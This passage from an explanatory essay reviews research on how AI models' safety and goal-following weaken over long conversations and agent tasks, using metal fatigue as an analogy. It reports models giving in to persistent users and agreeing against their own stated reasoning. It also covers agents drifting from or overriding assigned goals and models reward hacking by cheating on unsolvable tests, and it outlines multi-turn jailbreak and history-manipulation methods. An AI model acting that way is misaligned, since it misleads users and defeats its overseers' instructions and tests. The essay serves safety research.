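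Conversations ended when the model failed, so only those in which it had resisted reached the later rounds. This selection cannot explain a trend after round 2, because the same 11 conversations continued from there to round 10. A weakening attacker could explain it. Owiredu-Ashley had trained the attacker on single messages, and in earlier trials of 30 rounds it gradually abandoned its aim after about 15 rounds and began thanking its target. For the main experiment, Owiredu-Ashley shortened the conversations and told the attacker not to adopt the target's tone. If it still weakened, the models faced a lighter load by the end. The experiment also included only one conversation for each combination of model and aim, so the result is only suggestive.

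In *Adversarial Moral Stress Testing of Large Language Models*, Jamshidi, Khomh and colleagues (2026) report the opposite trend in three older models, GPT-4o, LLaMA-3-8B and DeepSeek-v3. They gave the models ethical dilemmas and added a new source of pressure in each round, such as urgency or a conflict of interest. A model could therefore have deteriorated because the load increased, without any wear.

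The study offers little support for a law of accumulation, partly because its measurements are hard to interpret and its results conflict. One measure adds up the size of every change between consecutive replies, whether for better or worse, so the total can never fall. One table gives GPT-4o a mean robustness of 0.46, below LLaMA-3-8B's 0.62, while another gives GPT-4o 0.93 after stress, well above LLaMA-3-8B's 0.54.

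Salmani and Lewis seem to conflict with the two studies that stopped at the first failure, perhaps partly because the studies measured different things. If a first failure does not become more likely as a conversation goes on, but failures tend to persist, the safe-response rate will fall in conversations that continue after a failure, but a study that stops at the first failure will find no rise in the hazard. The models also differ greatly in strength, so persistent failures may explain only part of the conflict.

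### Consistency with earlier replies

One result from Salmani and Lewis suggests that the user's persistence may play a part. They also had Llama Guard rate the simulated user's messages, and the share it considered safe generally rose as the conversation went on. After depth 30 to 40, about half or more of the user's messages were rated safe for most of the remaining conversation, while the model's replies continued to get worse. The model could therefore give a harmful reply even when the latest message was not openly harmful.

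A user may pursue a harmful aim through a message that looks harmless. "Could you give more detail?" is innocent by itself, but its meaning depends on what the model has just said. Salmani and Lewis give the same warning about indirect wording. They think earlier demands and concessions may influence later replies, though their experiment cannot show which is responsible.

The leading explanation is that models tend to continue in keeping with what they have already written. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, give this tendency a precise form within a single reply. They say that a model has autoregressive consistency on a set of texts if, for each text and every positive number ε, however small, there is a position c such that

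P(next token, given the first t tokens) > 1 − ε for every t > c

Under this definition, the model is almost certain how a text continues once enough of it is in place. Ordinary language is rarely this predictable, and Lyu and colleagues treat the definition as an idealisation. They tested a less strict version on Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B before safety training, using 256 harmful requests, each paired with one refusal and one harmful reply. In both the refusals and the harmful replies, the probability that the models gave to the actual next token rose sharply after the first few tokens and then levelled off at around 0.5.

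The same tendency may explain why safety training mainly affects the beginning of a reply. When a model learns to imitate a text, the adjustment to its score for each correct token is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability it already gives that token. A token with a probability of 0.5 produces an adjustment 50 times as large as one with a probability of 0.99. A model without safety training can already complete a refusal once someone has started it, so safety training mostly changes whether the model starts one.

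Applying this to a whole conversation requires a further assumption. Safety training has the most influence at the start of a reply, and each turn starts a new one. The model therefore has a new chance to refuse at every turn, which it does not have in the middle of a sentence. Its earlier replies can still act as examples to continue, but they may influence it less than the words it has just written.

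### What happens when researchers change the history

Stronger evidence comes from *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction*, by Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one behind *Time-to-Inconsistency*. They changed the earlier turns but kept the final message the same, so any change in the model's behaviour must have come from the history. Inserting a refusal made the model less likely to comply, especially when the refusal came late or replaced the opening exchange.

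Shuffling the earlier exchanges also reduced compliance. This is evidence against a simple sum like Miner's rule, which ignores order. But a shuffled conversation is less coherent, so the drop may reflect confusion rather than a lasting effect of the order.

Li and colleagues built these conversations to provoke failures, which limits what we can infer from them about ordinary users. On one set of harmful requests, their full procedure succeeded against Llama 3 8B 94% of the time. When they removed the accumulated history, the success rate dropped to roughly 70%, so the history made a considerable difference, but most of the failures did not depend on it.

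The change inside the model was also sudden. Li and colleagues measured the strength of a pattern of internal activity associated with refusal. It was 2.35 when the model received the original request directly, 0.13 after the first turn of their procedure, 0.08 after the second and about −0.01 after the third. Almost all of the decline came in one step, unlike the slow early growth of a fatigue crack. They conclude that a safety failure does not require gradual erosion. But they designed the opening of the conversation to cause a large shift, so a user who keeps repeating a plain request may have a more gradual effect.

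Another test of conversation history adapts Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which an authority figure told participants to give another person increasingly severe electric shocks. The shocks were fake. In the adaptation, 11 open-weight language models each decided whether to press a series of 12 buttons. Most reached or came close to the final button, but Kimi-K2.5 never pressed it.

The researchers sometimes deleted the comments a model had written beside its earlier decisions, leaving only a record of whether it had pressed the button. The models then reached the final button in 10.7 of 30 trials on average, compared with 7.5 when they could see their comments. Some of the comments expressed distress, so keeping them in the context may have made a later refusal more consistent with what came before, whereas a record of obedience alone may have made further obedience more likely.

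In another condition, the researchers wrote half of the button presses into the history themselves. The models reached the final button more often, as the consistency explanation predicts, but they also made only half as many decisions and so had fewer chances to refuse. Each button gave a stronger shock than the last, so the experiment combines the effects of repetition and increasing load. The researchers did not test whether the differences were statistically significant.

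### Does an early concession behave like a crack?

A concession would resemble a crack if it made a larger concession more likely under the same pressure from the user, and the larger one did the same in turn. Tang and colleagues provide the most useful data on this because they scored how firmly each reply held the correct position. They flagged a serious concession, which they call a soft cave, when a reply no longer contained the correct position but did not yet assert the false one.

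Soft caves did not precede most collapses in the factual conversations. The four commercial models collapsed 328 times, and at most 86 of those conversations contained a soft cave. Of the 72 conversations that lasted all 25 turns without a collapse, 53 contained one.

This does not mean that concessions protect a model. A conversation that lasts 25 turns has more opportunities for a soft cave than one that ends at turn 6, so models that held out longer would accumulate more of them even if they were harmful. Still, serious concessions often led to nothing worse, and models often collapsed without making one. Tang and colleagues likewise found that a drop in the strength of a model's position did not reliably predict a later collapse.

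Smaller concessions could still be the equivalent of cracks in metal. A model might concede that the user has a point, keep the correct answer in its reply, and then collapse on the next turn. The definition of collapse also leaves out some serious failures. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave discriminatory advice in 16 of the 38 stereotype conversations that it was counted as surviving. These did not count as collapses because it never stated the stereotype as a general truth. A broader definition might show a closer connection between early and late failures.

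The models' written reasoning, where available, gives little sign that they had lost the correct answer. The correct position still appeared in the reasoning for 50% to 89% of the collapses that Tang and colleagues analysed, depending on the model and subject. In one conversation, DeepSeek V4 Pro's reasoning described agreeing with the user as a lie and included a plan to correct it, but the reply omitted the correction. Written reasoning is not a complete record of what happens inside a model, but these cases look more like a decision to give in than a gradual loss of knowledge.

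Consistency also differs from crack growth because it can work in either direction, so a refusal may encourage further refusals just as a concession may encourage further concessions. The refusals inserted in Li and colleagues' experiment had this protective effect, which could also explain the firmer replies that Owiredu-Ashley observed. A model that resists repeated pressure might therefore become more resistant for the rest of the conversation, whereas a crack never makes metal stronger.

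### Three histories, one final message

A controlled experiment could determine whether length, pressure or the model's own concessions cause the later failures. Researchers would write one final request and place it after three different histories of the same length:

- In the neutral history, the user asks harmless questions and the model answers them.
- In the refusal history, the user presses for something harmful and the model refuses each time.
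- In the concession history, the user sends the same messages as in the refusal history, but the model gives a little ground each time.

The final request would also go to a model with an empty context, to provide a baseline. Each explanation predicts a different result.

| Cause of the later failures | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Length of the conversation | All three histories raise the failure rate by about the same amount |
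| The user's accumulated demands | The refusal and concession histories raise it equally, and the neutral history has little effect |
| The model's own concessions | The concession history raises it most, and the refusal history may even lower it |

The comparison between refusals and concessions is the most informative, because the user's messages are identical and only the model's replies differ. The researchers would have to write messages that make sense after either kind of reply, which rules out "You keep refusing." They would also need judges who see only the final request and reply, so that a hostile history cannot influence the verdict. They would need about 300 conversations for each history to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase in the failure rate from 20% to 30%.

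If concessions turn out to matter, researchers could test whether it is important that the model itself made them by presenting the same concessions as a transcript of someone else's conversation. If the concessions had much less influence in that form, as bad advice in documents did in Liu and colleagues' experiment with Gemini, the model would seem to be continuing its own role rather than simply reacting to unsafe text.

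Invented replies may differ from what the model would naturally write, so researchers could instead pause a real conversation and sample many replies to the same message. By chance, some replies would concede and others would refuse. Sending the same next message after each reply would show how much a concession raises the risk of another failure, since the conversation before the reply would be identical.

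Salmani and Lewis's trees could already support a first attempt, since they contain two replies to the same history at each of the model's turns. Where one reply was safe and the other unsafe, researchers could compare the model's later replies on the two branches. The simulated user responded differently to the two replies, so the comparison would include the effect of those new messages. It would still show whether an unsafe reply makes the rest of a conversation worse, which the published averages cannot show.

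## Long conversations in ordinary use

In the experiments on persistent users, a language model or a script usually played the user. Real people rarely set out to break a chatbot, but some talk to one for hundreds of turns, often about personal matters. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that ChatGPT's safeguards are more reliable in short exchanges, and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, ChatGPT might correctly point to a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but many messages later give an answer that goes against its safeguards.

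Since the weights stay the same, "degrade" can only mean that the training has less effect on later replies. OpenAI gave no failure rates and did not separate the effects of length, the user's messages and the chatbot's own earlier replies. Still, the company can observe far more ordinary ChatGPT conversations than outside researchers can, and it had little to gain from the admission.

### What OpenAI changed

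A week later, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that the company would send sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. In October, *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported results from a new set of long conversations chosen because models were likely to fail on them. OpenAI estimated that its latest models stayed more than 95% reliable.

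It also published a graph comparing two versions of GPT-5 on requests for instructions for suicide or self-harm. According to *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin and colleagues, 2026), the test ran to 40 turns. The August version gave fewer desirable replies as the number of earlier messages rose, while the October version remained more stable. This is better evidence of a decline than the August statement, and it suggests developers can reduce the decline.

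The cause is still unclear. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.1, a report on the model's safety tests, the company's tests of this kind typically use very long conversations that already contain bad replies from older models. If the October test did too, longer conversations may have contained more bad replies for the model to continue, and length itself may have mattered little.

In May 2026, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* described a further change called safety summaries. A separate model writes short factual notes about earlier signs of serious risk, such as suicidal intent or a wish to harm others. ChatGPT keeps the notes for a limited time and uses them in later conversations only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. OpenAI also trained ChatGPT to connect warning signs within a single conversation.

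| OpenAI's internal tests of difficult cases | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement in safe responses within one long conversation | 50% | 16% |
| Improvement across several conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant | 39% | 52% |

OpenAI did not publish the starting rates, so the size of these gains is hard to judge. A relative gain of 50% could mean a rise from 40% to 60%, which leaves 40% of the replies unsafe, or from 60% to 90%, which leaves 10%. The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. OpenAI found that users had no meaningful preference between ordinary conversations with the summaries and those without.

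Safety summaries address a problem that has no equivalent in metal fatigue. A request that looks harmless by itself may be dangerous after earlier signs of distress, so a model that answers at turn 60 exactly as it would have at turn 1 can fail even if its alignment hasn't eroded. Starting a new conversation doesn't solve this problem, because it removes the warning signs along with the pressure. OpenAI has since reported that GPT-6 Astra responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol in severe cases where the risk comes from the broader context.

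### How long conversations usually are

Most conversations are much shorter than the ones that cause concern. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) analysed 98,007 conversations from two public collections and found that users replied to an average of five chatbot answers per conversation. That average excludes conversations with only one exchange. In a sample of 4,000 customer-service conversations in *Screen Before You Serve* (2026), about a quarter had a single user message, the median was three, and the 95th percentile was ten.

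Some conversations run much longer on companion apps, which offer a chatbot as a friend, partner or fictional character. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023) covers 531,044 conversations on the Chai app on one day in October 2022. Half had ten messages or fewer, but 1.2% had more than 500 and 0.1% had more than 5,000, so the longest 0.1% together contained at least about as many messages as the shortest half. *PIPPA* (2023) reports a median of 10 turns per conversation, a mean of 40 and a maximum of 11,491 in donated logs from Character.AI, another companion app.

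A failure that occurs only in very long conversations could therefore affect a tiny share of conversations but a substantial share of the text the chatbot writes. The number of people at risk can also be large. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported more than 900 million weekly users. If the share was still 0.15%, about 1.35 million people a week would have had such conversations, though most of them may not have had long ones.

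### Logs from users with delusions

The Stanford "Delusional Spirals" corpus contains some of the longest conversations researchers have studied. For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations from 19 users. Some users had answered a survey for people who felt that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically, others came through the Human Line Project, which supports such people, and journalists referred several. The researchers excluded logs that showed no evidence of delusions. Where they could identify the chatbot, it was usually GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model.

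After reading samples of the logs, the team drew up 28 codes for what a message might contain, covering sycophancy, delusional content, romantic or friendly attachment, mental health, and self-harm or violence. Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, applied the codes to each message, with the three preceding messages as context.

On average across users, the chatbot praised or encouraged the user in 65% of its messages and claimed or implied that it was sentient in 21%. Users showed delusional thinking in about 15% of their messages. Gemini's labels were more reliable for some behaviors than for others. Human raters confirmed 13 of 14 messages it had flagged as claims of sentience, but only 4 of 13 it had flagged as attributing grand significance to the user or the user's ideas.

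In the case summaries, one user started by asking for career advice and later planned a wedding with a character the chatbot was playing. Another was writing a screenplay and fell in love with one of its characters after the chatbot took on the role. Such changes could take place over many conversations, and the median conversation in the corpus had only 14 messages. Of the 14 users with more than one conversation, 12 had their longest in the first half of their history, so most did not work up to longer and longer sessions.

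The statistical evidence of change within a conversation is weaker. Conversations continued, on average, more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest as after other messages. Moore and colleagues say this could mean safeguards degrade over many turns, but their calculation does not test that. It compares messages at the same relative position, such as halfway through. At the halfway point, a 1,000-message conversation has 500 messages left and a 100-message conversation has 50, so the calculation mostly shows which codes are more common in long conversations than in short ones. The result would look much the same if a chatbot flirted at a steady rate throughout every long conversation and never in a short one.

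Safeguards sometimes failed. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or referred them to help in 56.4% of cases and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. These figures combine early and late messages, so they do not show whether failures became more common. The corpus is also very uneven, since two of the 19 users supplied 48% of the messages.

### User and model as a loop

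When engineers test a metal part, the load does not depend on the part's condition. In a conversation, however, each reply helps shape the next message. If a user suggests a strange idea and the chatbot praises it, the user may come back with a stranger one, which is the equivalent of a heavier load.

Suppose each reply is 10% more extreme than the message before it, and the user then matches the reply. After 20 exchanges, the conversation is 6.7 times as extreme as at the start. If each reply is 10% milder, only 12% of the original intensity remains. In both cases the model responds to each message in the same way at turn 20 as at turn 1, so a spiral can develop even if nothing in the model wears down. Researchers also can't draw an S-N curve from such conversations, because the model's replies partly determine the load.

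Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, looked for a loop of this kind in logs from 19 users collected through the same channels. They estimated how each speaker's earlier delusional messages affected the odds that a later message would be delusional:

log odds = baseline + β₁ × z₁ + β₂ × z₂

Here z₁ is the accumulated influence of the speaker's own earlier delusional messages, and z₂ is the accumulated influence of the other party's. Each new delusional message raises the corresponding influence, which then decays exponentially. The β values convert these influences into log odds.

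| Influence | Strength, β | Half-life in turns | Average effect on log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User on own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on its own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

A user's delusional message had a strong but very brief effect on the chatbot. The chatbot's own earlier messages had the largest effect overall, roughly tripling the odds of another delusional reply on average. Mehta and colleagues compare the chatbot to a flywheel, a heavy wheel that keeps turning after it is pushed. The statistical model fit the data significantly worse when the chatbot's influence on the user was removed, which supports the idea that the user and chatbot influence each other.

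This pattern fits the explanation that models continue what they have already written. But unlike a crack, the influence of earlier messages fades. With a half-life of 2.52 turns, only about 6% would remain after ten replies with no new delusional message. In these conversations, another delusional message often arrived before the earlier influence had gone.

The analysis does not establish that earlier messages caused later ones, as Mehta and colleagues acknowledge. One problem is that their model has a separate baseline for each user but not for each conversation. If someone discusses mystical physics in one conversation and recipes in another, the delusional messages will cluster in the first, and the shared topic may look like lasting influence from earlier messages. Biswas and Lin found a similar effect when they studied how often users questioned or disputed a chatbot's answers. Users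 who had just done so seemed more likely to do it again, but this tendency was much smaller once Biswas and Lin accounted for differences between conversations.

The labelling could also exaggerate the persistence. The language model that classified each message also saw the three previous messages, so a delusional exchange may have made the model more likely to label the next message as delusional.

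### Tests that look only at the end

In a viewpoint in *JMIR Mental Health*, Morrin and colleagues argue that most safety tests look for a risky end point, such as a final reply that gives dangerous advice. If a chatbot confirms a delusion for 30 turns in one conversation and gently questions it in another, both can still end with the same acceptable reply, and a score for that reply would not show the difference.

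Many tests are also too short. The ones that Morrin and colleagues describe often last five to twelve turns, while harmful spirals can continue for hundreds of exchanges over days or weeks. In the customer-service tests in *Screen Before You Serve*, simulated conversations stopped at eight user turns, although about one in twenty real conversations reached ten or more.

Morrin and colleagues cite the case of a 16-year-old in California who died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversation with ChatGPT, including more than 3,000 messages about his mental health and suicidal thoughts. The chatbot allegedly ended up giving him instructions and offering to help with a note. OpenAI, which faces several mental-health lawsuits in a coordinated California proceeding, says that initial filings often leave out important facts. Even if the allegation is accurate, one case cannot show whether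 the length of the interaction caused the failure.

Morrin and colleagues propose scoring every turn, recording when a chatbot first confirms a delusion or offers help, and checking whether it keeps offering help. They also suggest counting the turns before the first sign of high risk, which is the kind of data needed to calculate a hazard. Because a transcript can't show a person's state of mind, they want researchers to ask participants how certain they feel after a conversation and to track effects such as lost sleep.

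Scoring every turn is most useful if early signs predict later harm. In Tang and colleagues' factual arguments, partial concessions gave little warning of a collapse. Delusional conversations may be different, since Morrin and colleagues cite research in which signs of a personal relationship usually appeared after the second turn and then built up. But Morrin and colleagues are arguing for better tests, and they report no new experiment comparing the two approaches.

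### Who has long conversations

Long and short conversations differ from the start, so it is hard to measure the effect of length by comparing them. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) reports an average of 3.13 turns for conversations about health, fitness, beauty or self-care and 2.96 for relationships and personal reflection, but only 1.35 for translation. Users differ as well. In a trial described in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), heavier users devoted a larger share of their conversations to small talk.

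The chatbot's replies can also affect how long a user stays. Suppose a chatbot always agrees with the user in half of its conversations and always corrects them in the other half. If 5% of users leave after each agreeable reply and 20% leave after each correction, then after 20 turns about 97% of the remaining conversations will be agreeable. An analyst might conclude that the chatbot had become more sycophantic, although its behavior had not changed in any conversation.

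Selection is an even greater problem in the Stanford logs, because every user had shown signs of delusion. The logs include no comparison group of people who had equally long conversations without harm, so they cannot show how often long conversations lead to delusions. They also cannot show whether these users would have developed delusions without a chatbot.

Inducing delusions in an experiment would be unethical, but a developer could still test a new safeguard by giving it to a randomly chosen half of its users. It could then compare the two groups on users' wellbeing and on the AI's replies late in conversations. The comparison would have to include everyone in each group, even those who left early, because the safeguard might change how long people stay.

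## Long agent tasks and accumulated goal conflict

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, such as searching the web or editing a file. The program carries out the action and adds the result to the context, and the model chooses again. A long task can take hundreds of these steps without anyone reading along, and the agent's actions and their results soon make up most of the context.

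Goal drift occurs when an agent's behaviour moves away from the goal in its instructions. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Gong and colleagues, 2026) uses the term broadly, to include any subgoal that takes over from the overall goal, as when an agent that has already found an actress's name runs three more searches about the same film. Drift of this kind only wastes effort, but in more serious cases an agent begins to serve an aim that conflicts with its assigned one.

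### A fund manager with two goals

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured drift by putting language models in charge of a simulated investment fund. They instructed the agent either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The stocks fell into two groups, so money spent on one goal could not serve the other. Each step was a trading quarter, in which the agent checked prices and bought or sold stocks. In the runs with pressure, it also received news articles and emails that favoured the other goal but contained no instruction to switch to it. If it began to drift, it received good news about its new strategy.

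The main score compares each run under pressure with an undisturbed one:

drift through action = share of budget invested in line with the goal, undisturbed − the same share under pressure

An agent that puts 80% of its budget into suitable stocks when undisturbed and 60% under pressure scores 0.2. The highest possible score is 1, and negative results count as zero. A second score, for drift through inaction, measures unsuitable stocks that the agent should have sold but still holds at the end.

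All four models drifted. When the instructions only stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for the profit goal and from 0.25 to 0.37 for the emissions goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, the more capable models, scored above 0.9 on the profit goal, while Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini scored between 0.5 and 0.6. Telling the models to pursue only the assigned goal and ignore the other almost eliminated the drift. Some of the drift may therefore have been a reasonable reading of a vague instruction. A fund manager who receives angry emails about pollution might well conclude that profit is not the only concern.

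To test the effect of length, Arike and colleagues used the stricter instructions and gave the agent a temporary goal. The agent had to pursue profit for up to 64 quarters as a means of cutting emissions later, then cut emissions for the last ten. All the models drifted more after a longer first phase. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters, even without hostile messages. Claude 3.5 Haiku mostly bought the right stocks after the switch but increasingly failed to sell the old ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's purchases never drifted in 240 runs, and it kept few unsuitable stocks even after 64 quarters, or more than 90,000 tokens.

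Text length explains little of this drift. When the researchers replaced the first phase with one equally long message that repeated a single token, drift fell sharply in almost every case. When they kept the incoming messages but replaced the agent's replies with random strings, drift grew with the number of strings. They conclude that agents copy the pattern of their earlier replies, but call the evidence only suggestive. An agent that copies nonsense cannot buy anything, and the score counts unspent money as drift, so the random-string test shows copying rather than a new preference for profit.

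If copying is the cause, the agent's history can do harm even when it contains no errors. The agent followed its instructions correctly in the first phase, and its past behaviour became a problem only when the goal changed, which makes it more like a habit than like damage.

The drift scores also cannot show whether an agent changed gradually, because they add up investments from the start of the scored period. Suppose an agent with the same budget each quarter serves its goal perfectly for 10 quarters, then abandons it completely. Its score would be zero after 10 quarters, 0.5 after 20 and 0.67 after 30. The rising score would look like slow erosion, although the behaviour changed in a single step.

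### Taking over from a weaker agent

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the trading experiment with newer models and a score that describes the portfolio in each quarter:

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (suitable stocks − unsuitable stocks) / total budget

The score is 0 if all the money is in suitable stocks, 0.5 if it is split equally between suitable and unsuitable stocks, and 1 if it is all in unsuitable stocks. An agent can therefore return to 0 by moving all its money back into suitable stocks.

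Over 30 quarters of direct pressure, GPT-4o mini drifted, but every newer model's drift stayed at zero apart from minor fluctuations. The researchers then gave the newer models the record of a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted and had them manage the fund for ten more quarters. They also had the newer models take over after GPT-4o mini had kept pursuing a temporary goal for ten quarters after it should have switched. In a second simulation, set in an emergency room, the agent had to put patients in order.

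| Test | Newer models that consistently kept or regained their goal |
|---|---|
| Trading, direct pressure for 30 quarters | All |
| Trading, takeover after 30 quarters of pressure | GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini |
| Trading, takeover after a 16-quarter temporary goal | GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning |
| Trading, takeover after a 32-quarter temporary goal | GPT-5.1 |
| Emergency room, takeover after pressure | All except Qwen3-235B |
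| Emergency room, takeover after a temporary goal | All except Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash |

The models that failed did so in different ways. After taking over from the agent that had been under pressure, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning generally made the drift worse. In the test with a 32-quarter temporary goal, most models named the right goal and spent new money on it, but they didn't sell the stocks that GPT-4o mini had left them.

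The portfolio, as well as the text, may have contributed to that second failure. A model that takes over a drifted fund starts with a high score and has to sell stocks to lower it. Giving it the same portfolio with a blank history would show how much the record itself contributes. All the takeovers after direct pressure also continued the same GPT-4o mini run, and a different run might have produced different results. The wording of the instructions mattered too, since GPT-5 mini recovered fully only when they explicitly required it to use the entire budget, including stocks it already held.

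Still, the result implies that a model can pick up a fault from a history that another model produced. Metal fatigue differs in this respect, because a new axle does not inherit the cracks of the one it replaces. Arike and colleagues had seen signs of such a transfer when Claude 3.5 Sonnet's purchases drifted after it continued GPT-4o mini's records. They never drifted when it continued its own, though most of the differences in that test were not statistically significant.

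Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, produced the same effect with a much simpler fault. Serval had Qwen3-8B number a long series of records and raised the number in one of the model's earlier replies by ten. In all 20 runs, the model was still counting from the false number about 20 steps later.

A model's own history can also override its instructions. Menon and colleagues let each model pursue profit for 15 quarters, then rewrote the instructions at the top of the context to demand lower emissions. The GPT and Gemini models switched, as did Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently kept pursuing profit. Their earlier behaviour outweighed the new goal, even though there had been no long period of pressure to wear down their commitment to it.

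### Missing goals and misdirected goals

*The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (Arjmandi, 2026) divides goal drift into two failures. In commitment drift, the goal is missing from later contexts, as when an agent told to open a red door loses the instruction and wanders off. In binding drift, the goal is still there, but the agent has lost the connection between the goal and the object it concerns, so it might push a blue door instead.

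Goals can disappear from the context because many programs shorten a long history by summarising it. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) found that such summaries drop rules that agents reliably follow when those rules are in the context. The effect was 8.3 times as large for an organisation's own policies as for hard safety rules.

Arjmandi tested the distinction on puzzle games, using an agent with two aids that could be switched off separately. One stored the agent's plan outside the model, and the other linked each goal to its object. Without the stored plan, the agent's rate of abandoning its plan rose from 0 to 1, while its rate of acting on the wrong object stayed at 0.

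The jump is less informative than it looks. In the runs without a stored plan, the program still computed the plan the complete agent would have followed but did not show it to the agent. The agent therefore scored 1 for failing to follow a plan it had never seen. Only two of the three runs produced a usable score, and no agent completed a level in any of the project's 52 runs. Binding drift never appeared, because ordinary code determined which object each action reached.

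Binding drift would resemble wear more closely than commitment drift, because the goal stays in place while its influence on behaviour weakens. It would count as wear only if errors became more frequent as text accumulated, which Arjmandi's experiment could not show. Commitment drift is more like a missing bolt, because the goal can be lost in a single step and putting the instruction back restores it.

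The drift in the trading experiments fits neither description well. The goal remained in the context, and many models could state it and identify which stocks suited it. They failed because something else in the context influenced their actions more.

### Goal conflict as a load

An agent can be under load even if nobody is trying to mislead it. Its instructions may clash with the values it learned in training, or it may be unable to reach its target by permitted means. It then faces the same conflict again with each new obstacle or failed attempt. Accumulated goal conflict resembles repeated loading more closely than a long document does, because the agent has to act under the conflict each time.

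*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) studies a clash between values in software projects. An agent completed 12 programming tasks in a row under an instruction to put one value above another, such as speed over security. In half of the experiments, the code contained comments with arguments against the instruction, ranging from a colleague's friendly tip to a warning about regulators. The researchers ran each experiment ten times and shuffled the tasks each time.

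When the instruction was to favour speed and the comments were in favour of security, GPT-5 mini's violation rate rose over successive tasks, reaching 100% by the ninth. In a separate check that counted only deliberate violations, the rate rose from zero to 100% over the same period. The order of the tasks was random, so harder tasks at the end cannot explain the rise. A constant chance of failure cannot explain it either, because the researchers scored every task, including those after a first violation, so a constant chance would have produced a flat rate.

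This is good evidence that something accumulated, but that could have been the comments or the agent's own earlier violations. The effect also varied greatly between models. Claude Haiku 4.5 almost always followed the same instruction, and so did Grok Code Fast 1, except in one run where it broke the instruction at every step.

A standing goal conflict had much less effect without the comments. GPT-5 mini, instructed to keep users' personal data for the sake of usefulness, almost never violated the instruction until comments argued for privacy, and then it did so nearly every time. In another pair of experiments, violations did rise without comments, but the check for deliberate violations found none, so the agents may have just failed to follow the instruction properly.

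In these cases, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 readily abandoned instructions that conflicted with security or privacy, but comments rarely persuaded them to abandon those values, which came from training. Grok Code Fast 1, however, gave up privacy under pressure.

Goal drift is not always a loss of alignment. In Menon and colleagues' emergency room scenario, the agent was assigned to treat insured patients before uninsured ones, and the deaths of critically ill patients put pressure on that goal. An agent that drifted toward treating the sickest patients first would get a bad score.

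### Failed attempts and cheating

Reward hacking, or cheating, is a clearer kind of misconduct. It means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task, for example by changing a test instead of fixing the program. If failed attempts wear down an agent's restraint, cheating should become more likely with each failure.

According to the Claude Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic looked for signs of this by tracking patterns in the model's internal activity that correspond to emotion concepts, such as desperation. These patterns do not establish that a model feels anything. In one case, a tool the model needed returned nothing 847 times in a row. The desperation pattern built up gradually, then fluctuated as the model tried increasingly unusual workarounds. Even after hundreds of failures, the model eventually apologized for having no answer instead of giving a false one.

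In a second case, Anthropic asked the model to prove an unprovable inequality. The desperation pattern rose during the failed attempts and fell when the model settled for a trivial version of the problem. Anthropic reports that such patterns sometimes rose before reward hacking, but it gives no rates, so these cases cannot show how much each failure adds to the risk.

Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) studied the question more systematically in *Breaking Bad*, building on Anthropic's finding that a desperation pattern can cause reward hacking. They had models write stories about everyday tasks that were going well or badly, none of which involved cheating. The difference in internal activity between the two sets gave them a signal they call task badness.

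They then told three models that a fix had failed the tests N times, and varied N from 1 to 20. Task badness rose with N and levelled off at around N = 10. It did not respond the same way to the test's duration in seconds, another number in the same message. The experiment varied the stated number of failures directly, but it measured an internal signal rather than cheating. The models only read about the repeated failures, so a single message was enough to produce the effect.

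To connect the signal to cheating, Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues gave Qwen3.6-27B a programming task with contradictory tests, which no honest solution could pass. They compared 48 runs in which the model cheated with 48 in which it did not. Over the ten turns before the first cheat, task badness rose from 3.8% to 6.1% of the total strength of the model's internal activity. In the honest runs, it rose by 0.2 percentage points over the comparable period. The two groups separated about five turns before the cheating began.

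No fixed level of task badness triggered the cheating, even though the rise looks like a gradual build-up. At some point, 73% of the honest runs reached the level at which the other runs cheated. The average would also climb gradually if task badness jumped suddenly in every run, but at a different turn in each.

After Qwen cheated, task badness fell to 0.8% by the end of the run, close to its level on solvable tasks. In this respect, task badness is more like the stress in a metal part, which disappears when the load is removed, than lasting damage such as a crack.

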